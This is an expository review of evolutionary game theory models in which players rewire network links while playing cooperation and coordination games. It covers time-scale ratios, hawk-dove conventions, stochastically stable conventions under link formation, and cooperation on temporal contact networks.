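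2. Otherwise, one link comes up for review. A player is satisfied with a link if the partner cooperates. A dissatisfied player may move their end of the link to a random neighbour of the old partner.

The time-scale ratio, W, measures how often players review their links relative to their behaviour. At W = 0 nobody changes links, and at W = 4 players review links four times as often as they review their behaviour.

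Suppose Ann cooperates, Ben defects and their link is selected. Ann wants to move it and Ben wants to keep it, and the one with the higher total payoff is more likely to prevail. If b is 2, c is 1 and each has 15 cooperators among 30 neighbours, Ann's payoff is 0 and Ben's is 30, so Ben has the advantage. At the strength of selection used in most of the simulations, Ann moves the link 46% of the time. If both defect, both want to move the link, and one of them does.

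Ann's new partner is one of Ben's neighbours. She doesn't know how this neighbour behaves, but it is reasonable to guess that they cooperate, since Ben has also been trying to link to cooperators.

Cooperators died out when W was small. Above a critical value of about 4, they eliminated the defectors, although b/c was only 2. Santos and colleagues contrast this with the rule for fixed networks, which would require b/c to exceed 30. The comparison isn't quite exact, because that rule assumes death-birth updating, while their players compare themselves with one neighbour, which is less favourable to cooperators. If anything, this difference makes the success of rewiring more impressive.

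With 1,000 players and 15,000 links, a ratio of four link reviews to each behaviour review means that only about a quarter of the links come up for review in the time each player takes, on average, to reconsider their behaviour once. Whether links change "faster" than behaviour can therefore depend on whether one counts changes per person or per link.

The critical ratio rises with the number of links per player, because there are more links to move. It also rises when payoffs more strongly affect who copies whom. When both are high, players have to leave bad partners quickly.

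Near the critical ratio, only a few cooperators survive for much of the time, and everyone tries to link to them. They become hubs, which helps cooperation when players compare total payoffs, as in this model. Links are therefore most unevenly distributed near the critical ratio. At higher ratios, more cooperators survive and the links are spread among them, so none collects as many.

### When one process can be ignored

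A modeller can treat very slow links as fixed. When links settle while behaviour hardly changes, the modeller can adjust the payoffs and then ignore the network. A person who often changes dinner companions but rarely changes their moral habits is close to this second case.

The range in between may be fairly narrow. Pacheco and colleagues simulated 100 players, half of them cooperators, starting from a complete network. The results differed much from both simple predictions only when the time-scale ratio, as they measured it, was between about 0.01 and 0.1. Above that range, the adjusted payoffs predicted the outcome, and below it the original game did. The crossover depended on the strength of selection, so these figures would not apply to other models.

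Both shortcuts assume that the faster process settles. But agents with slowly fading memories can keep a well-connected network for a million rounds before it splits. During that time, a modeller who uses the final network would predict behaviour from links that have not yet formed.

### Other rules for changing links

The outcome depends partly on the rule for changing links. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2017) uses a rule similar to the one above, in which a cooperator drops a defector and links to a random stranger. But in the main version defectors have no say in this, and nothing keeps the network connected. The process stops when no cooperator is linked to a defector, which can leave the cooperators in one part of the network and the defectors in another. Santos and colleagues' rule also protects cooperators, but it keeps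 everyone connected, so at high ratios the defectors become cooperators instead of splitting off.

Rapid changes to links can harm cooperation when players don't choose them. Antonioni and Tomassini (2011), in *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, randomly changed the links in networks with hubs, which support cooperation when they stay fixed. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma vanished when links changed as often as players revised their behaviour.

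Even when links respond to payoffs, changing them faster is not always better. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph*, simulated 1,000 players who join and leave groups. In each group, every cooperator pays 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by *r* (unrelated to the *r* above) and shared equally among all members. Players with higher total payoffs may join more groups, up to *a* times their total payoff, and everyone prefers groups that pay well.

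In a group of three with two cooperators and r = 4, the pot is worth 8, so the defector gets 2.67 and each cooperator gets 1.67 after subtracting the contribution of 1. If a is 0.8 and they belong to no other group, the defector's limit is 2.1 groups and a cooperator's is 1.3. The defector can therefore join other productive groups sooner, and their members cannot refuse. Yao and colleagues found that cooperation survived only when participation responded moderately to payoffs. Cooperators could not expand if the response was too weak, and defectors reached and destroyed their clusters if it was too strong. For some settings, cooperation repeatedly grew and collapsed.

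The result probably differs from Santos and colleagues' because quick reactions in their model let cooperators leave defectors, whereas in Yao and colleagues' model quick reactions also let defectors follow the cooperators.

These models also differ in what players know. Skyrms and Pemantle's visitors remember only their own rewards, while Santos and colleagues' players see how each neighbour behaves and can compare payoffs. According to *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites*, earlier theoretical work found that cooperation depended on both rapid rewiring and information about other people's reputations. Without that information, players who can change partners quickly may still lose out each time they link to a defector, because they cannot identify defectors in advance.

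In *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025), players learn when to rewire their links. The simulations compared three sets of payoffs under light, medium and heavy constraints on rewiring. With the most favourable payoffs, cooperation was high under every constraint. With intermediate payoffs, it began to decline as rewiring became harder, and with the least favourable, it collapsed under medium and heavy constraints. This suggests that the freedom to rewire matters most when payoffs are less favourable to cooperation.

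### When linking habits evolve too

A deeper problem is that these models mostly treat the readiness to make or drop links as given. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) lets this readiness evolve. In a group of 100, one individual dies at each step and a newborn replaces it. The newborn links to its parent, to each of the parent's contacts with one probability, and to each other member of the group with another. A cooperator gives up 0.5 to provide a benefit of 2, divided equally among its contacts.

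When these probabilities are fixed, cooperation does well if newborns make few random links. Parents pass on their behaviour along with some of their contacts, so cooperators mostly meet cooperators.

Akçay then let newborns also inherit the two probabilities, with small mutations. The simulations began with a random-link probability of one in a thousand, and cooperation spread quickly. But when nearly everyone cooperates, almost any new contact brings a benefit, so individuals who link at random do better than those who don't. The tendency to link at random therefore spread, cooperators lost their protection, and cooperation collapsed. Random linking did not fall again, although the selection for it weakened.

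A cost for each link can prevent the collapse by making indiscriminate linking unprofitable. With a benefit of 2, however, a population with a link cost of 0.4 was more cooperative than one with free links but had lower average fitness. When links are moderately or very costly, raising the benefit of cooperation can reduce cooperation, because it makes random links more tempting.

Akçay's individuals never drop a link or react to how a contact behaves, so his result shows that eagerness to form links can undermine cooperation, not that partner choice does. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008), the speed at which individuals adjust their links evolves, and competition between cooperators and defectors leads to an arms race in speed. Evolution may therefore either raise the time-scale ratio to a level that protects cooperation or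 destroy the sorting that cooperation needs. The outcome seems to depend on whether individuals can discriminate among partners, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### Hosts, guests and owners

Sorting by behaviour helps cooperators because they do best with other cooperators, but in games of conflict, players do best with someone who behaves differently. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, study the *hawk-dove game*, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game. Suppose a hawk gets 1 against a dove and the dove gets 0.2, while two doves get 0.6 each and two hawks get nothing. In a well-mixed population with no convention, players settle on playing dove a third of the time, and their average payoff is only 0.33.

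If players visit each other, a convention can prevent fights by using the roles of host and visitor to decide who gives way. Under an ownership norm, the host plays hawk and the visitor plays dove. The reverse holds under a host–guest norm. With either norm, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0.2, an average of 0.6.

Biologists have long used the ownership norm, under which individuals are aggressive at home but not away, to explain why animals defend territories. The host–guest norm reverses these roles and prevents fights equally well. When agents in a model by Foley and colleagues chose at random whom to visit, each norm emerged about half the time.

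They then let agents learn whom to visit from past rewards, much as in Skyrms and Pemantle's model. Agents learned separately how to behave as hosts and as visitors, slowly forgot old rewards and occasionally made errors. The host–guest norm now emerged in the great majority of simulations. This result held for populations of 20 to 2,000, and even when the payoffs moderately favoured the ownership norm.

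Most populations reached the norm through a star, with one popular host at the centre. An agent who happens to give way as a host is rewarding to visit, so others visit more often and learn to play hawk there. The host then learns that giving way is the best reply to these guests. The host must also visit someone each round, and eventually finds another host who gives way. Playing hawk on that visit earns a payoff of 1, so the popular host now plays dove at home and hawk away. Others soon learn the same pattern. An aggressive host drives visitors away and so has little influence on what they learn.

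The speed of link learning mattered less than in the stag hunt, although slower learning made the host–guest norm less common. Errors mattered more, because without them the process could stop halfway, with a few hubs following the norm among themselves and everyone else always playing hawk.

Once everyone follows the host–guest norm, all hosts are equally good to visit and the star becomes a nearly uniform network. Anyone who saw only that final network would think the population was well mixed, in which case neither norm should have an advantage, and would miss that the earlier links had determined the outcome.

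Foley and colleagues conclude that ownership is unlikely to be common just because it helps avoid fights. Animals probably defend territories because the territories are worth having. In their model, a host that gives way loses little and can recover or find another place. If territories were scarce and an animal needed one to breed, a host that gave way could lose its chance of offspring. The ownership norm would then have an advantage that the simulations leave out.

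## Which convention a population settles on

In the models of the last section, norms emerged from gradual learning. Most economists who study conventions instead assume that players choose myopic best responses and occasionally make random mistakes. A *convention* is a state in which everyone takes the same action, and these economists usually ask which conventions are stochastically stable.

Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2014), in *Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination*, use these payoffs for a group of 101 people:

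| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Use A | 4 | 3 |
| Use B | 1 | 5 |

A and B could be document formats. A-users can open most B files, while B-users can open few A files. B is payoff-dominant because everyone does best if all use B. A is risk-dominant because it earns 3.5 on average against an evenly split population, while B earns 3.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose everyone exchanges files with everyone else. A is at least as good as B when 40% or more of a person's 100 partners use A. If everyone uses B, 40 people have to switch to A by mistake before anyone else has a reason to follow, whereas if everyone uses A, 60 have to switch to B.

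As with the six stag hunters earlier, the change that needs fewer mistakes becomes far more likely than the reverse as mistakes become rarer, so the population spends nearly all its time at A, although everyone would earn more at B. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) showed that only the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable in large populations of this kind, because fewer than half of the players have to err to bring it in and more than half to drive it out. Young (1993) reached the same result for players who see only a sample of recent play.

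But the wait can be extremely long. If each of the 101 people errs 1% of the time, the chance that at least 40 err in the same round is about one in 10⁵². Kandori and coauthors recognized this problem, as Weidenholzer (2010) recounts in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*. They gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which has too many users for independent mistakes to displace it in any reasonable time.

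Ellison (1993) found that the wait is much shorter if people interact only with their neighbours. If the 101 people are arranged in a circle, each has two neighbours. Someone with one neighbour using A and one using B gets 4 + 3 = 7 by using A and 1 + 5 = 6 by using B. A single A-user can therefore convert both neighbours, who convert theirs, until everyone uses A. The A-user may switch back before the neighbours react, but someone errs in 64% of rounds, so another chance soon comes.

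On the circle, a population in which everyone uses A needs at least 50 mistakes to leave that convention, because any two adjacent A-users keep each other at A, and A then spreads from them. The circle and the complete network have the same long-run convention, but the population would reach it within a human lifetime only on the circle.

On a grid where each person has four neighbours, a lone A-user converts nobody. Two A-users who touch at a corner can convert the two people who border both of them, which makes a square of four. Each A-user in the square has two A-using neighbours and keeps A, while the B-users beside the square have only one and keep B. The two formats can then coexist until another mistake at the edge lets the square grow. Ellison showed that the expected wait for A doesn't depend on the size of the population here either.

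Morris (2000) studied when different actions can coexist if nobody makes mistakes. In *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, Jackson and Watts (2001) summarise the condition on the network: roughly, a person's neighbours' neighbours tend to be that person's neighbours too. Coexistence also depends on the payoffs. On a line, half the players can use A and half B if the two conventions give the same payoff and a mismatch gives zero, because the two players at the boundary are then indifferent. With the document payoffs, the boundary would move until everyone used A.

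### The star

On some fixed networks, the risk-dominant convention is not the only one a population can settle on. Jackson and Watts consider four players in a game where two partners get 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. A is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. A player should choose A if at least a quarter of their neighbours do.

On the complete network, a single mistake can move the players from all-B to all-A, while moving them back takes three mistakes. On a star, however, the outer players' payoffs depend only on their own action and the centre's. If the centre switches from A to B by mistake and the outer players reconsider before the centre does, they all switch to B. One mistake is therefore enough in either direction, and both conventions are stochastically stable.

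All-A is more common than all-B because only a mistake by the centre can end it, whereas any player's mistake can end all-B. If each player is equally likely to reconsider next, the group spends close to 90% of its time at all-A and 10% at all-B when mistakes are rare.

With the document payoffs, one mistake by the centre is also enough to move the population from either convention to the other. On a star, the population therefore spends a lasting share of the time in the better convention, which it would not do on a circle or a complete network.

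### Ten players who choose their links

Jackson and Watts let players choose their partners. In each period, one pair reviews its link and then one player reviews their action. A link needs both players' consent, and both pay for it. Players occasionally make random errors, called trembles, in both kinds of decision.

Suppose ten players on a fixed complete network have the same payoffs of 3, 1 and 0. A player who sees three A-users among nine partners gets 9 from A and 6 from B, so leaving all-B takes three mistakes. Leaving all-A takes seven, because B gives a higher payoff only when at least seven of the nine partners use it. With seven, a player gets 7 from B and 6 from A. All-A is therefore the only stochastically stable state.

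Now let the players choose their links, with each link costing both of its players 0.5. A link between two A-users is worth 2.5 to each, and one between two B-users is worth 0.5 to each. A link between an A-user and a B-user earns them nothing and costs each 0.5, so both want to cut it.

Suppose everyone uses A and two players switch to B by mistake. The other eight cut their links to them, and the two keep the link they share. Neither wants to return to A, because her only partner uses B. If a third player later makes the same mistake, she too can lose her old links and join the pair. The B-group grows this way until only two A-users remain. One more mistake leaves the last A-user without partners. Jackson and Watts assume that isolated players reply to the population's average behaviour, so she switches as well.

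The whole change takes nine mistakes, more than the seven on the fixed network, but no more than two have to occur close together. The small B-group is like the intermediate animal in Ellison's analogy, where a mouse evolves into a bat through two mutations. This evolution happens much sooner if the intermediate animal, which has only a flap of skin, can survive.

The same steps lead from all-B to all-A. One mistake can shift a divided population in either direction, but leaving either full convention takes two mistakes. Therefore, only the two full conventions are stochastically stable.

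In both of them, every player ends up linked to every other player. If a researcher treated this complete network as fixed, the model would predict all-A. The network that the players form has the same shape, but it does not stay complete when someone deviates.

Jackson and Watts's *Proposition 1* also covers other link costs. If a link costs more than 1 and less than 3, links between B-users are not worth having and only all-A is stochastically stable. If even links between A-users and B-users were worth their cost, nobody would cut a link on purpose, and the population would settle on the risk-dominant convention, as it does on the fixed complete network.

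Although the two conventions tie, all-A should be much more common than all-B, even in the limit of rare mistakes. Two B-users among eight A-users are safe only when all 16 of their links to A-users have gone. If each pair and each player is equally likely to come up for review, the chance that this happens before either B-user reconsiders is less than one in a million. Two A-users among eight B-users can become safe much more easily, because each needs to lose only six of its eight links to B-users before A becomes the better reply.

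Jackson and Watts add that their reasoning may fail if links are far more rigid than actions, because players would return to the old action before the network had adjusted. The speed at which links change relative to actions also mattered in Skyrms and Pemantle's stag hunt simulations.

### Why two models of chosen links disagree

Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Network formation and social coordination*, also let players choose their partners, but found that the population settles on a single convention. Players coordinate on the risk-dominant action when the cost of a link is below a certain threshold, and on the efficient action when it is above. In the model, one player can create a link alone by paying for it.

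Weidenholzer presents a simplified version in which only the player who pays for a link earns anything from it. Applied to the 101 document users, it gives these numbers:

| Cost of a link | Mistakes needed to leave all-A | Mistakes needed to leave all-B | Long-run convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | A |
| 2.5 | 43 | 58 | B |
| 3.5 | 25 | 75 | B |

The winning convention changes when the cost of a link passes 2. When the cost is low, everyone links to everyone, so the count is the same as on a fixed complete network. When a link costs 3.5, nobody wants a partner who uses the other format. A link is then worth 0.5 between A-users and 1.5 between B-users, so links to 25 B-users are worth as much to a B-user as links to 75 A-users are to an A-user. The risk-dominant action is valuable because it protects players against a mismatch, and players who can avoid mismatched partners no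 longer need that protection.

In Jackson and Watts's model, by contrast, both conventions are stochastically stable in this game at any link cost between 1 and 4.

Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2003) report in a working paper of the same title that their result also holds if both players have to propose a link, so consent does not seem to explain the difference. Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2010), in an earlier version of their paper, trace it to whether a player can change action and links at the same time.

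Suppose that 30 of the 101 people use B, that links cost 3.5, and that the two groups have no links between them. Ann, who uses A, earns 35 in total from her 70 links to the other A-users. She would earn 45 from 30 links to B-users if she used B too. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, she switches to B and replaces her links at the same time, and the other A-users then do the same. In Jackson and Watts's model, she can't make this move without a mistake, because changing her format first would leave her matching none of her partners, and linking to a B-user first would connect her to someone she doesn't match.

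With separate decisions, a small group can survive until another mistake adds a member, regardless of how attractive the group is. With joint decisions, the members of a divided population all move to the more attractive side, and the better convention needs fewer mistakes to become that side.

Treating the decisions as joint seems right for someone who changes jobs and gets new colleagues and the new firm's software at the same time. Treating them as separate better fits someone who has to choose software while their colleagues stay the same.

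Jackson and Watts report that Droste, Gilles and Johnson (2000) still required both players to consent to a link, but made links between distant players more costly. The players then formed local neighbourhoods, and the risk-dominant convention was again the only stochastically stable one.

### When people can keep only a few links

Most people deal with only a small part of any population. Staudigl and Weidenholzer mention a study which found that economists had fewer than two co-authors on average. In their model, each person can make at most k links but can receive any number. As in the simplified model above, only the person who makes a link earns from it, and people change their links and actions together.

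If links are free, the document game gives the following counts:

| Links allowed per person | Mistakes needed to leave all-A | Mistakes needed to leave all-B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 75 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 44 | 56 |
| 20 | 15 | 85 |

If each person has 20 links, an A-user among A-users earns 20 × 4 = 80. If 15 people switch to B, anyone who joins them can link to all 15 and to five A-users, which also earns 15 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 80, so the others can start to switch too. Returning to A is hard because a small number of remaining B-users can fill most of each person's links.

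Staudigl and Weidenholzer prove that if nobody can link to more than half of the others, the population always settles on the efficient convention at any link cost that leaves links between A-users worth having. With low link costs, the same holds for games with more than two actions if one action is payoff-dominant and the population is large.

Unequal limits can make the change even easier. In one example, two of the 101 people can make one link each, and the others can make 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 100. If the person who can make 100 links switches to B by mistake, the two people with one link each prefer to link to a B-user, so they switch too. There are now three B-users, enough to fill both links of the person who can make two, who also switches, and the rest follow in order of their limits. With the document payoffs and free links, one mistake is enough to move the population from A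 to B, while it takes 40 to move it back. With other payoffs, switching can also spread in the opposite direction, from the people with the most links to those with the fewest.

Jackson and Watts also limited the number of links. This changed which networks formed but generally not which conventions were stable, since players still joined a new group one mistake at a time. When they instead made each additional link reduce a player's payoff by more than the last, they found a five-player example in which only the efficient convention was stochastically stable, although the other convention was risk-dominant.

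The efficient convention also loses its advantage in Staudigl and Weidenholzer's model if people cannot move all their links at once. Suppose that each person has two links but can redirect only one when changing format. Two people may at some point happen to receive both links from everyone else. If those two switch from B to A by mistake, the others can replace only one of them, which leaves each with one partner using A and one using B. A is the better reply to an even split, so they switch to A. Two mistakes can also take the population from A to B, and both conventions are stochastically stable. This supports the explanation that the efficient convention wins because decisions are joint.

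### Links that other people make

Some relationships benefit both sides, whoever started them. A trader gains from customers who approach her as well as from suppliers she approaches. Cui and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Lock-in through passive connections*, add the benefits of links started by others to a model with limited links and find that both conventions can coexist.

Suppose that each person can make one link and that links are free. Ann and Ben use A, and Ben has linked to Ann. If Ann links to a third A-user, she gets 4 from each of the two links, or 8 in total. If she switches to B and links to a B-user, she gets 5 from that link but only 1 from Ben's, which she cannot redirect, or 6 in total, so she stays with A. Without Ben's link, she would get 4 from using A and 5 from using B, so she would switch.

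In Cui and Weidenholzer's example with seven people, three A-users can lock one another in while the other four use B. All-A, all-B and this mixture are stochastically stable, because a series of single mistakes can lead from any of them to any other. In a large population, all-A is no longer stochastically stable, because the number of mistakes needed to reach it rises with the number of people. Cui and Weidenholzer suggest that lock-in may help explain why different systems of measurement coexisted for so long. Traders who changed to a better system would have lost some of the value of their existing customers.

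People may also sort themselves by something other than the convention. In Bilancini and Boncinelli's *Social Coordination with Locally Observable Types* (2015), two types of people dislike dealing with each other. They can't recognise a stranger's type in advance, but they can see which action the stranger takes. If dealing with the other type lowers payoffs enough, one type ends up using A and the other B, because people can then use the action to tell whom to avoid. If it lowers payoffs only a little, everyone uses the efficient action.

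### Moving to another place

A person may also change partners by moving. In a model that Ely first circulated in 1998, there are two locations, and people interact with everyone at their own. They care about their average payoff per neighbour. Suppose that 100 document users all live in one town and use A. If one of them mistakenly both moves to an empty town and adopts B, the next person can join them and earn an average of 5, compared with 4 at home. Everyone may then follow. A returns only if 40 people make mistakes, so B is the long-run convention.

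Moving is free in this model and the outcome is efficient, whereas free links favoured A in the model of Goyal and Vega-Redondo. Weidenholzer attributes the difference to this model's use of average payoffs. If people cared about their total payoff, one partner worth 5 could not compete with 98 partners worth 4 each. Staudigl and Weidenholzer note that, as Ely proved, the efficient outcome also requires people to choose their location and action together.

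Anwar (2002) limited how many people each town could hold. If there are 100 people and each of the two towns has room for 80, one town may at times have only 20. When everyone uses A, 12 mistakes in the small town are enough to switch it to B. People then move there until it is full, after which it takes 32 mistakes to switch it back. In the long run, the full town uses B and the smaller one uses A. If each town has room for only 55, it takes 27 mistakes to switch the smaller town to B and 22 to switch it back once it is full, and both towns use A in the long run.

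A limit on links helps the efficient convention, but a limit on places can stop it from reaching everyone. In the model with limited links, any number of people can link to the same B-user, so nobody is excluded. If popular people could accept only a few partners, the two limits might have more similar effects.

### If some mistakes are likelier than others

All these counts treat mistakes as equally or almost equally likely. Jackson and Watts point out that Young (1998) found the risk-dominant convention to be the only stochastically stable one on every fixed network, which seems to contradict their result for the star network. But Young assumed that people are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff they would lose by it.

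Suppose, for example, that the probability of a mistake is a small number ε raised to the power of the payoff it loses. On the four-player star, an outer player who switches to A from all-B loses 1, and the centre may then follow without a mistake. The most likely way out of all-A is for two outer players to switch to B by mistake, losing 3 each, and then for the centre to do the same, losing 1. The probabilities of leaving all-B and all-A are therefore of order ε and ε⁷, so only all-A is stochastically stable.

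The tie in the game with ten players who choose their links would probably break too, because the first person to leave all-A gives up 27, while the first to leave all-B gives up 9. Jackson and Watts say that their results still hold if some mistakes are more likely than others, as long as the ratio between their probabilities stays bounded as mistakes become rare. They regard Young's assumption as extreme, because even a small difference in payoffs makes one mistake infinitely more likely than another in the limit. The assumption suits people who slightly misjudge payoffs, but it is less suited to typing errors.

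Bergin and Lipman (1996) showed that the error model can also reverse the result on a complete network. Suppose people at the worse convention, A, are dissatisfied and experiment with probability ε, while people at B experiment with probability ε². The 40 mistakes needed to leave all-B then have a probability of order ε⁸⁰, while the 60 needed to leave all-A have a probability of order ε⁶⁰, so the population settles on B. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) describes their theorem as a kind of folk theorem, because a suitable choice of error rates can select any state that is stable without mistakes.

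Kim and Wong found that adding an action nobody would choose can change which convention a population settles on. In the document game, a third action could be sending infected files, which makes a partner who uses A lose 2,000, a partner who uses B lose 1,000 and the sender lose 3,000. If one person on a complete network does this by mistake, B becomes the better format for everyone else, so a single mistake can end a convention in which everyone uses A.

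According to Weidenholzer, neither change matters much in a large population on a circle. An infected file makes two neighbours switch to B, but A soon spreads back from the people beyond them. With Bergin and Lipman's error rates, leaving all-B takes one mistake of order ε², while the number of mistakes needed to leave all-A grows with the population. The prediction of A is therefore much more reliable for people with a few fixed neighbours than for people who all deal with one another.

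Models in which players choose their links also differ in how long a change of convention takes. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model with a link cost of 3.5, the population eventually settles on the efficient convention, but only after 25 of 101 people err in the same round. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of this in any round is less than one in 10²⁶, so a group that starts at A will in practice stay there. If links are free but each person can make only two, as in Staudigl and Weidenholzer's model, two B-users are enough to attract everyone else. At the same error rate, at least two people err in 27% of rounds, so the group could plausibly change its convention within days.

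## Whether partner choice matters, or only change of partners

When players can drop defectors, cooperation may spread because players choose their partners or simply because their partners change. If cooperation also spreads when partners change without the players choosing them, as in an office where the manager reassigns seats at random, choice cannot be the whole explanation.

Moving people around breaks up the clusters in which cooperators survive, so there was good reason to expect the lottery to only harm cooperation.

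### Networks that switch for outside reasons

Su and colleagues start with a list of networks, each of which links the same players differently. Every step of their model goes as follows:

1. Everyone plays the donation game with each neighbour in the current network and adds up the payoffs.
2. One random player copies a neighbour, and neighbours with higher payoffs are slightly more likely to be copied.
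3. The network stays as it is or switches to another on the list, with probabilities that depend only on which network is in place.

The meeting-time method for fixed networks can be extended to find the threshold for cooperation when the network changes. It still traces two players' behaviour back to a common source, but it now follows the lines of descent through whichever networks were in place at the time. For two networks of 40 players, this requires solving 1,560 equations for the meeting times, instead of 780 for a single fixed network.

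In the simplest example, half of the players form a star and the other half form a complete network. A single link joins the star's centre to one player in the complete network. When the network switches, the two halves swap structures.

If either network stays fixed, selection can favour cooperation only in populations of fewer than 17. In larger ones the critical b/c is negative, at about −N/2, so selection favours spite. If the networks switch after each player has reconsidered once on average, the critical b/c is about 7, even in a very large population. That is low for networks this dense, since in a population of 1,000 the average player has about 250 neighbours at any moment.

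Slower switching raises the threshold. These values follow from their formula for very large populations:

| Times each player reconsiders between switches | Required b/c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 106 |

The two halves also need to be of similar size. If one has 90% of the players, the threshold in the first row rises from 7 to 21.7.

### How switching rescues cooperators

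Suppose there are 40 players, with b = 10 and c = 1, and that on the fixed network everyone in the star cooperates and everyone in the dense half defects. The first player in the dense half to copy the star's centre gives help through 20 links and receives it through only one, for a payoff of −10. The 19 defectors around this player earn 10 each, so cooperation rarely spreads further. The population stays divided until the star's centre happens to copy a defector. The star's outer players soon defect too, because they have nobody else to copy.

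A switch lets cooperators skip the step they cannot manage. Their half becomes dense, so they earn a lot from one another, and the defectors' half becomes a star. What happens in that half now depends on the player at its centre, who has 19 defecting neighbours earning nothing and one cooperating neighbour earning 170. With δ at 0.002, the central player copies the cooperator 6.6% of the time when reconsidering, compared with 5% if payoffs had no effect. When a star of cooperators instead borders a dense half of defectors, the central player copies the defector only 5.0% of the time.

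Cooperators in the dense half can still be exploited, but Su and colleagues find that cooperation grows faster in the star than it shrinks in the dense half. They report a similar effect with more communities. In a network of 1,200 players in eight communities, switching lowered the threshold for cooperation from 188 to 3.5. Switching also helped when the communities were random networks, as long as sparse and dense ones changed places. Under birth-death updating, switching made it harder for spite to evolve, but the threshold for cooperation remained negative.

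Without communities, the result reverses. Switching between two random networks made cooperation harder than keeping either one, as the argument about broken clusters would suggest. So changing partners has no consistent effect on cooperation, because the effect depends on which networks the players switch between.

### Uneven density and uneven speed

Su and colleagues also studied *burstiness*, or activity that comes in bursts, in networks without communities. They took networks of 100 players with an average of 20 neighbours, divided each network's links between two new networks, and let the population switch between the two.

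When links are divided equally between periods, the average player always has ten neighbours. When the division is very unequal, the average player has few neighbours in one period and nearly 20 in the next, and the threshold for cooperation roughly doubles. Su and colleagues call this unevenness spatial burstiness. Cooperators can form partnerships while links are sparse, but defectors can reach them when the network becomes dense.

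Temporal burstiness means that the speed of switching varies. Some networks might last until each player has reconsidered 0.1 times on average, and others until each has reconsidered 1.9 times. The average duration is the same as with steady switching, but in the most uneven case the threshold was typically about 20% lower. Rapid switching destroys clusters, but this effect is outweighed by the large clusters that cooperators build during the long periods without switching.

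The general claim that variation across places hurts cooperation and variation over time helps it therefore needs qualification. In the star example, density also varies from place to place, and cooperation benefits because the dense and sparse places swap.

### Contacts recorded at work and at school

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, used records of who was in face-to-face contact during each 20-second interval. An earlier version of the paper, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2016), *Evolution of Cooperation on Temporal Networks*, gives the size of each group: 113 people at a conference, 92 in an office building, and 180 and 327 students at a French high school in two separate years.

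The researchers divided each record into windows of between one hour and one day. For each window, they built a network linking each pair of people who had met during it. Simulated players played a prisoner's dilemma on each network for a set number of rounds before moving to the next, and the sequence restarted when the record ran out. Half the players cooperated at first, and players sometimes copied neighbours who had done better. For comparison, the researchers ran the same game on one fixed network linking every pair who had ever met.

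The changing networks supported more cooperation at almost every payoff for defecting, unless players had too few rounds on each network for clusters to form. An earlier study had concluded that changing contacts favour selfish behaviour. Li and colleagues attribute that result to the study allowing only one round per network.

The measure of how much a network changes is the share of links present in only one of two successive windows, out of all links present in either. If Ann–Ben and Ben–Cara are linked in one window, and Ann–Ben and Cara–Dan in the next, two of the three links differ, so the measure is 0.67. Cooperation did best at an intermediate value. With very short windows, each network has few links and most of them soon disappear, which leaves few lasting links from which clusters can form. With day-long windows, the networks are dense and change slowly, and defectors can exploit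 many partners.

Li and colleagues also shuffled the times and partners of the recorded contacts, which removed people's bursts of activity. Cooperation rose, so burstiness had reduced it in the recorded data, whereas burstiness increased cooperation in Su and colleagues' model. Burstiness means different things in the two papers. In the recorded data, each person has busy and quiet periods, often at different times from other people, which makes it hard for a group of cooperators to stay in contact. In Su and colleagues' model, the whole network goes through fast and slow periods together.

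### A fairer comparison

Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing partners from the effect of having fewer links. Their fixed network treats everyone a person ever met as a permanent partner, so it has far more links than the network in any single window, and extra links often reduce cooperation. In their tests on artificial networks, the advantage of changing networks shrank as more of the links were active at once. The peak at an intermediate window has the same problem, because a longer window both slows the turnover and adds links.

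Antonioni and Tomassini randomly changed networks with hubs while keeping the number of links constant. In one version, they replaced the whole network with a new one of the same kind. Averaged over a range of prisoner's dilemmas, 13.1% of players cooperated on the fixed network, 2.5% when the network was replaced every ten rounds, and 0.9% when it was replaced every round.

More recent work on takeover by a single cooperator also suggests that random change makes cooperation harder once density is held constant. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, drew a series of sparse networks at random from the links of a larger one. The longer players stayed on each sparse network, the lower the benefit that cooperation needed. In the limit, they never leave the first one, which is then a sparse fixed network. Alternating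 between networks with hubs and networks with equal degrees was worse for cooperation than drawing every network from the same source.

The same paper found that changing links can reverse the effect of hubs. Networks with hubs supported cooperation better than networks with equal degrees when 30% of the links were active at a time, but worse when 70% were active. Behaviour spreads quickly through a hub, so cooperation can spread further before the links change. In dense networks this advantage is smaller and no longer makes up for the harm that hubs do under weak selection. The pattern also appeared in contacts recorded at the conference and in a hospital, where the real networks did better than artificial ones with nearly equal degrees when time windows lasted 30 minutes, and worse when they lasted six hours.

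### When the well-connected meet

The order of meetings can matter even if the list of meetings stays the same. In *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025) let the network of games change but keep the network of copying fixed, so a player can copy anyone they ever interact with but earns payoffs only from current contacts. Zhao and colleagues instead fix the network of games and let the network of copying change.

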